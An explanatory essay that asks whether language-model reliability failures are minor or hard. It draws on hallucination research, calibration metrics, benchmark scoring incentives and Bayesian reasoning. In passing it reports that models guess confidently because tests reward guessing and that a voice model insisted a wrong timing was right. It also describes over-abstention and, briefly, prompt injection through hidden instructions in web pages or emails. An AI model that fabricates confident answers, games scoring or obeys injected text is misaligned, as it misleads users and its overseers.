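# Are the reliability failures of language models a minor engineering limitation or a hard open problem?

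## What counts as a reliability failure, and what "minor" and "hard" can mean

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue a passage word by word. Developers train these models further to answer questions and carry out tasks, and use them in ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and many business products. The models usually handle everyday questions well, but they also make mistakes that are hard to catch because wrong answers are written as fluently as right ones. Some researchers regard these mistakes as an engineering defect with known remedies, while others see an open research problem or something that no method could remove.

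OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports that when the company's staff asked a widely used chatbot for the title of the PhD dissertation of Adam Tauman Kalai, an OpenAI researcher, it gave three different titles, all wrong. When they asked for his birthday, it gave three wrong dates. The technical paper behind that account, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), describes the trials a little differently. Three chatbots each gave one wrong title, and a single model, DeepSeek-V3, gave three wrong birthdays in three attempts, although the prompt told it to answer only if it knew. Those models are now old, but *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports that in November 2025, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek each invented a different meaning for the letters PGGB.

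A reliability failure is a wrong, unsupported or inconsistent output on a task where the user had reason to expect a right one. A chatbot's wrong guess at next week's lottery numbers therefore doesn't count. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) similarly say in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a claim about reliability needs a definition of failure, a statement of the operating conditions, and evidence. By their standard, a system that detects a gap in its reasoning and hands the question to a person has behaved reliably, and a right answer that rests on an invalid argument is still a failure of reasoning.

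### Four failures that often go under one name

The birthday trials contain four separate failures. The first is that the dates were false. Most people call this a hallucination, but the word has no settled meaning. OpenAI reserves it for plausible falsehoods. In *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on Kalai's MIT lecture, Horokh and Rizzo (2026) apply it to any false information that a model outputs. Other researchers include statements that nothing in the training text or the prompt supports. For a dispute about difficulty, the most useful definition is a plausible but false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. The definition includes "presents as fact" because a wrong guess does much less harm when the model marks it as a guess.

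DeepSeek-V3 also answered when it should have abstained, meaning declined to give a specific answer, for instance by saying "I don't know". *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of abstention, also describes partial abstention, in which a model says it doesn't know and then guesses anyway. The opposite fault is over-abstention, in which a model declines questions it would have answered correctly. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) documents this on true-or-false questions. With "Unknown" among the options, models abstained on 34.5% of these questions, compared with at most 7.4% of questions with four choices. When the researchers removed that option and reran the true-or-false questions on which the models had wrongly abstained, the models got between 52.5% and 83.4% of them right, where random guessing would give 50%.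 Part of the abstention therefore came from the question format and had little to do with ignorance.

The three birthday answers also contained no warning that they might be wrong. A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Kalai and colleagues borrow the standard comparison with a weather forecaster, who is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days forecast to have a 30% chance of rain. The birthday answers included no confidence level, but a date given without qualification reads as nearly certain, and all three dates were wrong.

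The dates also contradicted one another. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, a paper of April 2026, calls this confabulation, meaning that a model answers without the knowledge to support an answer, so repeated samples disagree. But inconsistency and falsehood don't always occur together. An agent (a model that uses software tools to act on someone's behalf) may approve a refund in three runs and deny the same refund in two. A model may also repeat a popular misconception identically every time because it appears so often in the training text, and any safeguard that works by comparing repeated answers would miss it.

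### Counting answers and measuring confidence

When a question has one right answer, a model can get it right, get it wrong or abstain. Its accuracy, error and abstention rates are the shares of questions with each outcome. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI reports 22% accuracy, 26% errors and 52% abstentions for its gpt-5-thinking-mini, against 24%, 75% and 1% for the older o4-mini. A leaderboard that shows only accuracy puts o4-mini ahead, even though it gives wrong answers almost three times as often.

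Another useful figure is the conditional hallucination rate, which is how often a model gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining, among the questions it did not answer correctly. The rate is 33% for gpt-5-thinking-mini (26 out of 78) and about 99% for o4-mini (75 out of 76). The newer model is far better, but this rate makes it look somewhat better than it is, because when it did answer, it was wrong more than half the time (26 out of 48).

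The same metric name can mean different things in different papers. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) measures "abstention rate" only on questions that call for abstention, so a high rate is good. A high rate over all questions may simply mean that the model is useless. The paper also counts every abstention on an answerable question as over-abstention, even if the model would have answered incorrectly.

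Confidence needs its own measures. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) use three common ones. They ask each agent to rate its confidence after it finishes a task.

- Calibration error: sort the answers into groups by stated confidence. In each group take the gap between the average confidence and the share of right answers, then average the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group. Zero is perfect.
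- Brier score: count a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and average (confidence − outcome)² over all answers. Zero is again perfect, and a model that always states 50% scores 0.25. No model can improve its expected score by stating anything other than its true estimate.
- AUROC: the chance that a randomly chosen right answer carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means that confidence does not separate right from wrong at all, and 1 means that it separates them completely.

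(Rabanser and colleagues subtract the first two from 1, so that higher is better throughout.)

Suppose three models answer the same ten questions. Model A gives 50% confidence for every answer and gets five right. Model B gives 100% for every answer and gets eight right. Model C gives 80% for five answers, four of which are right, and 20% for the other five, one of which is right.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
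|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 5 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Accuracy / error / abstention if the model answers only above 60% confidence | 0 / 0 / 100% | 80 / 20 / 0% | 40 / 10 / 50% |

Model A is perfectly calibrated but wrong half the time. Model B is the most accurate of the three but overconfident. B still has a better Brier score than A, because the score depends on accuracy as well as calibration.

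The comparison between A and C matters more for the dispute. They have the same accuracy and calibration error, but only C's confidence helps a reader decide which answers to check. A forecaster who gave the annual average chance of rain every morning would be calibrated in the same way as A. If each model answers only when its confidence is above 60%, C keeps four of its five right answers and drops four of its five errors, while A answers nothing.

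Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and found that calibration had improved noticeably in the recent ones. AUROC had generally improved on τ-bench, a simulation of customer service, but not on GAIA, a set of research and file-handling tasks, where some of the newest models did worse. So on GAIA, the newer models' stated confidence is closer to their overall success rate, but it doesn't distinguish their failures from their successes any better.

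To measure consistency, they run each task five times, compute (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs, and average over tasks. Five successes give a score of 1, and three give 0.04. Five failures also give 1, so an agent that never succeeds has perfect consistency, and the score means little without the agent's accuracy.

### Five claims inside "easy" and "hard"

Developers can intervene at two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in large amounts of text. The text isn't labeled true or false, so the model learns what fluent writing looks like. With enough text it stops making spelling errors, because spelling follows regular patterns, but it has no way to infer a pet's birthday that wasn't in the text. In post-training, developers train the resulting base model further on instructions, on people's preferences between answers and on graded tasks,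 often to reduce hallucinations. Someone who calls the problem hard may mean that pretraining cannot avoid errors about facts like the birthday, or may mean that post-training has so far failed to remove them, which does not follow from the first claim.

There are at least five things that a person might be asserting:

1. A remedy exists and is cheap.
2. A remedy exists, but it takes away something else that users value.
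3. A remedy exists, but developers have reasons not to adopt it.
4. Nobody has a remedy yet, though present methods could reach one.
5. No method could succeed.

Calibration offers the best precedent for a simple remedy. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that neural networks had become worse calibrated even as their classification errors fell. It also found that the most effective repair was often temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw scores by a single constant and leaves its predictions unchanged. Those networks chose among fixed labels, and free text is harder, but the improvement that Rabanser and colleagues measured suggests that calibration is still one of the more tractable parts of the problem. Model B shows the limits of this repair. Lowering its confidence from 100% to 80% on every answer would reduce its calibration error to zero, but its AUROC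 would stay at 0.5, and two of its ten answers would still be wrong, with the same confidence as the correct ones.

Remedies that work on the answers themselves tend to have bigger drawbacks. By 2024, Wen and colleagues had collected evidence that training models on examples of "I don't know" could make them refuse questions they should have answered. In a more recent experiment without training, Kalai and colleagues had a model answer each SimpleQA question twice and then judge whether its two answers agreed. They counted disagreement as an abstention. Judging from their published scores, GPT-5's error rate fell from about 44% to 14%, while its accuracy fell from 49% to 42%. For Gemini 3 Pro, errors fell from about 28% to 9% and accuracy from 71% to 61%. Whether that is a good trade depends on the user, since someone looking for a lead to follow up may prefer the guesses. Every user also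 pays for three calls to the model instead of one.

The same experiment illustrates a remedy that incentives block. Most benchmarks score an abstention as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so their scores reflect the loss of accuracy but not the much larger drop in errors. This makes the second and third claims easy to confuse. The way to tell them apart is to ask whether users would still object to the remedy if nobody published a ranking.

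Consistency is a candidate for the fourth claim. Rabanser and colleagues found it low across all the models they tested, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones, so consistency does not seem to improve automatically with capability. Calibration and safety did improve, which they suspect is because developers deliberately trained for them, and they want consistency to get the same attention. Their hope is reasonable, but it is not yet evidence that present methods will make models consistent. The fourth claim is generally the hardest of the five to establish because it concerns results that nobody has obtained.

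Perfect accuracy is impossible because some questions have no answer that anyone could determine, but a system can avoid hallucination. Kalai and colleagues describe one that answers only what its calculator and its database of questions and answers cover, and otherwise outputs "I don't know". It never hallucinates, but it would be of little use as an assistant. Anyone arguing that hallucination is unavoidable therefore has to specify how wide a range of questions the system must answer.

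The first claim describes a "minor engineering limitation" and the fifth a "fundamentally hard" problem. People misunderstand each other about the three in between. If a remedy has drawbacks, the problem is minor when they are small or likely to shrink, and close to fundamental when they cannot be removed. If a remedy is blocked, the problem is technically small but institutionally difficult. A problem that is unsolved but within reach of present methods is hard in the way most research is, which is well short of fundamental. OpenAI can write of a "straightforward fix" and also call hallucinations "stubbornly hard to fully solve" without contradicting itself, because the fix concerns how benchmarks score answers and the difficulty lies in eliminating the errors altogether.

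That last phrase points to a further ambiguity about whether the goal is to reduce failures, eliminate them or signal them. Reducing failures means lowering the error rate, as when gpt-5-thinking-mini made about a third as many errors as o4-mini. Eliminating them means having no failures over some stated range of tasks. Signalling them means that the user can tell which answers to distrust, even if the number of wrong answers stays the same. The appropriate goal depends on the use. Rabanser and colleagues observe that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system. A person reviewing its work could tolerate the 10% failure rate if the agent flagged the doubtful cases. If nobody reviews the work, flagging a case helps only if the system then stops.

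Someone can consistently hold that reducing errors is easy, that getting a model to signal them is an open problem, and that eliminating them across every question a user might ask is impossible. A laboratory's failure to reach zero errors is evidence about whether they can be eliminated, but much weaker evidence about how hard it would be to halve them.

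## The argument that an easy problem would already have been fixed

If a good garage has had a car for a month and the engine still stalls, the owner will suspect something worse than a loose wire. Many people reason the same way about language models. The companies that build them employ excellent researchers, spend enormous sums and describe unreliability as a serious problem, yet the models still make things up. Spelled out, the reasoning is:

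1. The laboratory believes that the problem is serious.
2. It would gain from a fix.
3. It has the people and the computing power to find one.
4. It has had enough time.
5. The problem remains.
6. So the problem is probably not easy.

The argument from persistence supports only a probable conclusion, because skilled people can miss an easy fix. "Easy" here means technically easy, so the problem still counts as easy if developers have a simple remedy and don't use it. Some critics of the argument believe this has happened.

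### The record since 2023

In March 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, to imagine that language models had created little economic value by 2030, and to explain why. Sutskever said twice that he didn't expect this, but if he had to pick a cause, it would be reliability, because people would still have to double-check every answer. He compared the models to a self-driving Tesla, which seems able to do everything but still has a long way to go before anyone can rely on it. He also said that optimists who work on a technology tend to underestimate how long it will take.

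Three months later, at an event in Delhi, a computer scientist asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, what he would do about hallucinations. O'Brien reported in *Tech experts are starting to doubt that ChatGPT and A.I. ‘hallucinations’ will …* (2023) that Altman thought OpenAI would get the problem to "a much, much better place" in a year and a half or two years, and that by then people would no longer be talking about it. Others O'Brien quoted were less hopeful. Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, expected models to be wrong at some rate because they are designed to predict the next word. The linguist Emily Bender said the problem wasn't fixable, and that even if developers tuned the models to be right more often, the remaining errors would probably be more obscure and so harder to notice.

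Altman's window ran from about December 2024 to June 2025. His prediction that people would stop talking about hallucinations failed. In June 2025, the news site Axios published *Why AI is still making things up* (2025), and in September OpenAI called hallucinations "stubbornly hard to fully solve". His prediction of a "much better place" is harder to judge because he gave no number. In June, o4-mini was still a recent OpenAI model. The comparable GPT-5 model came out in August and made about a third as many errors on SimpleQA. This large improvement came a little late, and almost entirely from declining more questions.

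Leaders at other laboratories still name reliability as a weakness. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called consistency "probably one of the biggest issues" at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Google DeepMind CEO on AI safety, agentic systems at India summit* (2026). He said that systems able to win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad can still get elementary mathematics wrong if someone phrases the question a certain way. He thinks developers must fix this before they can build AI that rivals human intelligence, which he put five to eight years away, according to Observer's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026).

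A missed forecast is better evidence that a problem is hard than persistence alone, because an outsider who sees only that the problem remains can't tell whether the company tried to fix it. Altman presumably knew what OpenAI was planning when he gave his estimate, so the miss suggests that either the work was harder or OpenAI put less effort into it than he expected. He may also never have held the belief very firmly. He was on a world tour promoting his company, and he was answering a hostile question in front of an audience.

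### The "straightforward fix"

The "straightforward fix" in OpenAI's September 2025 post changes only how benchmarks are scored. OpenAI wants test designers to penalize confident errors more than admissions of uncertainty, and to give partial credit when a model expresses doubt appropriately.

OpenAI expects that if the scoring changed, developers would more widely use techniques for reducing hallucinations, including some that already exist. It believes that adding a few hallucination tests wouldn't be enough, because hundreds of tests that score only accuracy would still favor guessing. The fix is therefore easy to describe, but many separate groups would have to change their tests.

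Developers would then still have to train a model to abstain at the right moments. Santosh Vempala, who co-wrote the technical paper behind the post, was cautious about this in an interview for IBM's *The hidden incentives driving AI hallucinations*. He said one possible change would be to penalize "I don't know" less than a wrong prediction during pretraining, but that this might have other undesirable consequences. His caution concerns only that change, and developers have other options in post-training. Even so, Vempala helped to propose the straightforward fix for scoring but did not present the matching change to training as straightforward.

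The word "fully" similarly limits "stubbornly hard", and OpenAI's post also denied that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. Anyone who quotes "stubbornly hard" as an admission that little can be done, or "straightforward fix" as an admission that OpenAI could have ended hallucinations at any time, has misread the phrase.

### How far persistence should move an estimate

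Bayes's rule is the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Here the evidence is that the problem has persisted, and the rule gives:

P(easy | persisted) = P(persisted | easy) × P(easy) ÷ [P(persisted | easy) × P(easy) + P(persisted | hard) × P(hard)]

Here "hard" simply means "not easy", and the vertical bar means "given that".

Suppose someone starts out thinking the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. She thinks a hard problem would have had a 0.9 chance of lasting this long, and an easy one a 0.3 chance. By Bayes' rule, her probability that the problem is easy falls from 0.5 to (0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.15 / 0.60 = 0.25.

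Her colleague agrees with all her estimates except the 0.3. He thinks companies leave easy problems unfixed all the time, so he puts the chance that the failures would persist at 0.8 even if the problem is easy. His probability that the problem is easy is then 0.40 ÷ 0.85, or 47%, so years of failure have barely lowered it from 50%.

| Chance that an easy problem would have persisted | Probability that the problem is easy, starting from 50% |
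|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% |
| 0.3 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 36% |
| 0.8 | 47% |
| 0.9 | 50% |

The other likelihood makes little difference, because nearly everyone agrees that a hard problem would probably still be around. If she keeps the 0.3 and changes the 0.9 to 0.8 or 1, her answer moves only to 27% or 23%. A person's starting probability does affect their final one. Someone who was 80% confident that the problem was easy would fall to 57% with her numbers and to 78% with his. But how far the argument should shift anyone's view depends almost entirely on the chance that an easy problem would have lasted this long.

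Nobody has measured that chance, but it depends on how quickly laboratories fix easy problems and how often something other than difficulty stops them. Suppose a laboratory has a 50% chance each year of finding and shipping the remedy for an easy problem when nothing stands in the way. Four years after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the chance that the problem would remain is 1 in 16, or about 6%. Now suppose an obstacle unrelated to difficulty, such as a lack of commercial interest, might block the remedy altogether. If the chance of such an obstacle is 25%, the overall chance that the problem remains is about 30%. If it is 80%, the overall chance is about 81%.

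After a few years, the disputed likelihood is roughly the probability that something other than difficulty is preventing a fix. The two colleagues may agree completely about the technology and disagree about how companies behave. Waiting won't settle their disagreement, because with a 25% chance of a blockage, another four years of failure would lower the likelihood only from 0.30 to 0.25.

In *The definition of insanity is doing the same thing over and over*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus applies the argument to the whole industry. If only one model hallucinated, he writes, the cause could be a bug in that model. Since ChatGPT, Gemini, Mistral, Llama and Grok all hallucinate, he concludes that hallucinations are "absolutely core to how LLMs work" and that the field needs approaches based on different ideas.

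The five failures aren't independent, because these companies train broadly similar models on broadly similar text, hire from the same pool of researchers and advertise their scores on many of the same benchmarks. If the failures were independent, and each had a probability of 0.9 if the problem is hard and 0.3 if it is easy, each would triple the odds of "hard" against "easy". Together they would multiply the odds by 243 and leave "easy" below half a percent. If one common cause explains all five, the other four add nothing to the first. Marcus takes the common cause to be the design of the models. OpenAI's explanation is that the whole industry scores its models in a way that rewards guessing, which would produce the same pattern.

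His conclusion is also much stronger than "probably not easy". Suppose the five claims inside "easy" and "hard", which run from a low-effort remedy to no possible remedy, each start with a 20% chance. Suppose also that the failures had a 10% chance of persisting if a low-effort remedy was available and nothing was in the way, a 90% chance under each of the three claims in between, and were certain to persist if no remedy is possible. The chance of a low-effort remedy then drops from 20% to about 3%. The chance that no remedy is possible rises only from 20% to 26%, because persistence is almost as likely under the three claims in between. Years of failure can therefore count heavily against the most optimistic view without doing much to support the most pessimistic one. Showing that hallucinations are unavoidable takes a different kind of argument, such as a mathematical proof.

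### Two readings of the same effort

In *Don't hallucinations show that modern AIs are weak?* (2025), a page on the website for their book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares note that a fix for hallucinations would be lucrative and that many people are working on one. This could mean that somebody will soon stumble on the necessary insight, or that the problem is particularly stubborn, since several years of this work haven't solved it. Yudkowsky and Soares don't choose between the two. Their case that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone doesn't depend on the answer, because they expect somebody to build more reliable systems eventually.

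The two readings are compatible, since one is about how difficult the problem has been and the other is about how soon it will be solved. Each year without a solution is a reason to think the problem is harder than previously estimated, but the large amount of money and talent devoted to it makes a solution next year more likely, however hard it is. Someone can therefore think that the problem is hard and that it may be solved soon.

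In mid-2025, Yudkowsky and Soares considered whether hallucinations might end through a clever trick that made existing reasoning models much more robust, or through a new idea as disruptive as the transformer, the design that underlies current language models. Progress since then looks more gradual. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported that the hallucination rate had fallen from 12.2% to 4.2%, according to The Next Web (2026). One would expect a decline like this from a problem with many partial remedies, not from a sudden breakthrough or a standstill.

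### How well the premises hold

Public statements are weak evidence that a laboratory regards a problem as serious. Some are just modesty, as when Altman told his Indian audience, to laughter, that he probably trusted ChatGPT's answers less than anyone on Earth. Others may serve the speaker's interests. Storchan (2026), in *IA : le modèle économique de ChatGPT repose sur ses hallucinations*, reads OpenAI's post as institutional positioning as well as research. He argues that by conceding a limit, the company could present its chatbot as an assistant that works with tools such as web search rather than as a replacement for an encyclopedia. He wrongly takes OpenAI to be declaring hallucinations inherent in the models' statistical design, when the post lists their inevitability among common misconceptions. But he is right that a company can gain from admitting a limit. Its failure to solve the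 problem is easier to excuse if the problem is hard, and customers have less reason to leave if every laboratory has the same problem.

However, a company that admits its product is unreliable risks losing sales, and people usually give more credit to an admission against the speaker's interest than to a boast. Sutskever had also left OpenAI by November 2025, when he said in an interview that he found it confusing that models do so well on evaluations while their economic impact lags "dramatically" behind (quoted in Wegner (2026), *Ilya Sutskever Spills the Beans on AGI*). This resembles the disappointment he had thought unlikely in 2023, although he doesn't attribute it to reliability in the quoted passage. He was by then running a competing company built around new research, so he too had a motive for thinking that the established approach lacked something.

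Laboratories' actions are more informative. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind built a test of whether models get easy questions right every time, and that a competitor's model came first with 92.4%. That result suggests the company didn't build the test for publicity.

The premises about gain and resources are plausible, with qualifications. Sutskever's point about double-checking explains most of the gain, because a model saves much less work if a person has to verify every answer. But the president of Jasper, which sells AI writing tools to marketing firms, told O'Brien that hallucinations were "an added bonus" because they gave his customers ideas. The argument also depends on the share of its budget that a laboratory spends on reliability, which is much harder to learn than the total. *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered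 Why Language Models Hallucinate*, an article in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, starts from the same facts as the argument from persistence, a huge prize and only moderate progress after about three years, but concludes that the industry hadn't spent enough on the problem. In terms of Bayes's rule, this amounts to assigning a high probability to the problem persisting even if it is easy.

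The weakest premise is that "the problem remains", because it treats reliability failures as either present or absent when they come in degrees. SimpleQA errors fell between o4-mini and the GPT-5 model, which supports the claim that laboratories could easily halve errors. The remaining errors are evidence only against the claim that laboratories could easily *eliminate* errors.

Expanding use can also hide progress. Storchan observes that as people give models longer and more complex tasks, the number of factual claims to verify grows faster than people can check them. Suppose a model's error rate per statement falls from 12% to 4%, while the reports people ask it to write grow from ten statements to thirty. Each report still contains 1.2 errors on average, so a user who compares the number of errors in this year's report with last year's will see no improvement.

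Developers presumably fix the easier failures first, so the ones that remain are also harder than average. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge describes a failure that may be one of the harder ones. In a well-known riddle, a father dies in a car crash, a surgeon refuses to operate on the injured boy because "he is my son", and the surgeon turns out to be the mother. In an altered version the mother dies, so the surgeon is plainly the father. Models in 2025 gave answers such as "the boy's other mother", because they were fitting a new question to a familiar pattern. Training a model to say "I don't know" when it is unsure won't help if nothing in its processing marks the question as unfamiliar. The Algorithmic Bridge predicts no meaningful reduction in hallucinations until someone solves this general problem of unfamiliar inputs. That prediction now looks too pessimistic if OpenAI's reported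 decline is even roughly right, but it may well hold for the errors that remain.

### Other problems once called unsolved

We can also estimate how long an easy problem survives by looking at other well-known weaknesses. Models very quickly overcame one of them, their poor performance on ARC-AGI-2, a set of colored-grid puzzles in which the solver has to work out a rule from a few examples. Leading models reportedly scored about 3.0% in May 2025 and 95.0% by September 2026, though the later figure comes from OpenAI's own table for GPT-6 Astra.

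Such self-reported figures need some caution. Fortune compared archived copies of the launch page and found that OpenAI had changed five numbers after publication, according to The Next Web's article *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. One was Astra's hallucination rate, which went from 4.2% to 2% and back. But the general trend on these puzzles doesn't depend on OpenAI's table. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the tests, scored the same model at 62.7% on the successor test, ARC-AGI-3, using its standard setup. When the foundation released that test in March 2026, its own paper reported that the best score among leading models was about half a percent.

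Anyone who concluded from a score of 3% in May 2025 that the models lacked some basic ability to reason about new situations would have looked rash sixteen months later. A low score is therefore a poor guide to how long a weakness will last. This doesn't mean the puzzles were easy, because even a hard problem can be solved quickly when companies spend enough money on it.

Prompt injection, by contrast, has not been fixed. In this attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or an email, and an AI agent that reads the text follows them instead of its user's request. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) calls this an open challenge that the company expects to work on for years and that is unlikely ever to be fully "solved". In August 2026 the security foundation OWASP ranked it as the greatest risk in language model applications for the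 third year running, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). It wouldn't have made the top ten based on recorded incidents alone. OWASP says few successful attacks reach a public database because security teams work hard to prevent them. A problem can therefore stay unsolved for years while people limit the damage.

Hallucination has something in common with both the grid puzzles and prompt injection. Like the puzzles, many factual questions have one right answer that a developer can check, so models can be trained on large numbers of them. And no attacker is searching for new ways to make the model hallucinate, whereas people who use prompt injection adapt to each defense, much as fraudsters do. But users can ask about anything, and for many of their questions nobody has a checked answer to train on. This suggests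 that hallucination should decline fairly quickly on questions with checkable answers and more slowly on the rest, though two comparisons are too few to estimate either rate.

A much smaller fault is a more direct example of an easy problem that persisted. In April 2026 an interviewer showed Altman a video in which a user asked ChatGPT's voice mode to time his run, stopped it after a few seconds and was told that he had taken more than ten minutes. The model then insisted that it was right. In *Sam Altman Watches Awkwardly As He’s Shown Bizarre ChatGPT Issue*, Landymore reports that Altman called this a "known issue", said the voice model had no tool for starting a timer, and guessed that a fix would take "maybe another year". Phone assistants have been able to set timers for more than a decade, so the missing tool can hardly be a research problem, though getting the model to tell users that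 it has no timer may be harder. OpenAI evidently knew about an easy fault and left it in place. But a missing timer probably costs the company very little, whereas hallucinations affect almost everything it sells. The colleague who puts the likelihood at 0.8 would therefore need examples in which a company left an easy problem unfixed even though it was costing the company a lot of money.

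## The reply that known fixes have not been given priority

Someone who thinks hallucinations are easy to fix can argue that companies know the remedy but don't use it because it would cost them more than the errors do. This would explain why the errors persist without assuming that companies overlooked a cheap remedy for years. OpenAI researchers have developed the fullest version of this reply, which starts with how the industry grades its models.

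### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". In OpenAI's example, a model that guesses a stranger's birthday at random has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Over 3,650 of these questions, a model that always guesses would score about ten points on average, and a model that always answers "I don't know" would score zero. The guessing model would also give about 3,640 wrong answers, which wouldn't lower its score.

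OpenAI's technical paper gives a short general proof that abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes, as long as the question has some answer that the grader would accept. Abstaining always scores zero, while at least one possible answer has a chance of being right and so has an expected score above zero. This also holds for a model that can search the web, since a guess still carries no penalty when the search finds nothing.

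The proof identifies the best strategy for a high score, but it doesn't show that any model follows it. Models would follow it only if developers built and selected them to score well. Kalai and colleagues believe developers do this, because scores influence the choice of data, design and algorithms throughout development.

*Worth Reading* (2026), a short post on the ipSpace blog, reports a similar view from the essayist Scott Alexander, who thinks that so-called hallucinations are shameless guesses, because training rewards right answers and doesn't penalize wrong ones. The post's author suspects that the word "hallucinations" also suits AI companies, since people are responsible for their guesses but not always for their hallucinations.

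Alexander's description fits some stages of training better than others. Pretraining does penalize wrong predictions. Its standard loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave the text that actually came next. Suppose a model has no information about when someone was born. If it spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, its loss is ln 365, or about 5.9, whichever date is right. If it puts 90% on one date and spreads the rest evenly over the others, its loss rises to about 8.2 whenever the favored date is wrong, which is nearly always. Pretraining therefore discourages misplaced confidence. But when a user asks for the birthday, the model has to write something, and in the texts it learned from, a date usually comes next. It outputs one of the 365, and the user sees a definite date with no sign that the model gave the other 364 the same probability.

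Post-training can weaken even this hidden calibration. OpenAI reprints plots showing that GPT-4, a model from 2023, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterward. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers and a grader rewards the good ones. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration has since improved noticeably in recent models, so developers can apparently repair at least some of the damage.

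### A penalty that sets the threshold

If the failures arise because tests don't penalize wrong guesses, the obvious remedy is to penalize them. OpenAI proposes that each test question include an instruction to answer only if the model is more than t confident, where t is a threshold such as 50% or 90%. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points.

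To see why this penalty matches the threshold, let p be the model's probability of being right. If it answers, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering is better than abstaining when this is above zero. Multiplying by 1 − t turns the condition into p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t. Once expanded, both sides contain −pt, which cancels and leaves p > t.

With t = 0.5, a wrong answer loses 1 point. Answering at 60% confidence has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the model should answer. At 40% the expected score is −0.2, so it should abstain. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. The expected score at 80% confidence is then 0.8 − 1.8 = −1, so the model should abstain, and at 95% it is 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5, so it should answer. (For t = 0.75, the 2025 paper gives a penalty of 2, but the formula and the 2026 version both give 3.) Ordinary right-or-wrong grading has t = 0.

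Examiners have long used such penalties. OpenAI's examples are India's engineering and medical entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT and GRE. Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the penalty, which they call an "open rubric". If the penalty is secret, a model that rarely guesses does best when the penalty is high, and one that guesses often does best when it is low, so no single model can be best at every penalty unless it is always right. If the question states the penalty, one model can adjust how often it guesses, much as a student guesses more in an exam than in conversation.

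The two models that OpenAI compared on SimpleQA, o4-mini (24% right, 75% wrong) and gpt-5-thinking-mini (22% right, 26% wrong), show how much the choice of penalty matters. Applying the penalties to those rates gives the following scores per 100 questions:

| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini | A model that always abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 22 | 0 |
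| 0.5 | 1 | −51 | −4 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −201 | −56 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −651 | −212 | 0 |

The ranking reverses once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 0.04 points, because the two models differ by only 2 percentage points in accuracy but by 49 in errors. A designer who thinks errors do any noticeable harm should therefore prefer the newer model. But from t = 0.5 upward, both models score worse than one that answers nothing. This comparison is somewhat unfair, because the models' instructions did not mention a penalty.

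### What the main benchmarks reward

OpenAI examined ten influential benchmarks in mid-2025 to find out how common right-or-wrong grading is. Eight came from two well-known leaderboards, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard. The other two were SWE-bench, in which models fix bugs in real software, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions.

Nine of the ten benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know". GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR were multiple-choice, and BBH was partly so. Omni-MATH and the hardest section of MATH checked whether a model's answer was equivalent to the correct one. SWE-bench checked whether the repaired program passed its tests, so answering "I don't know" scored the same as submitting a bad repair. IFEval checked whether a model had followed instructions such as avoiding commas.

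The exception was WildBench, which uses another language model to grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4 points, and a fair reply with faults such as hallucinations gets 5 or 6. A reply of "I don't know" could therefore score lower than one containing a hallucination. Language models used as graders also sometimes accept long wrong answers, even in mathematics.

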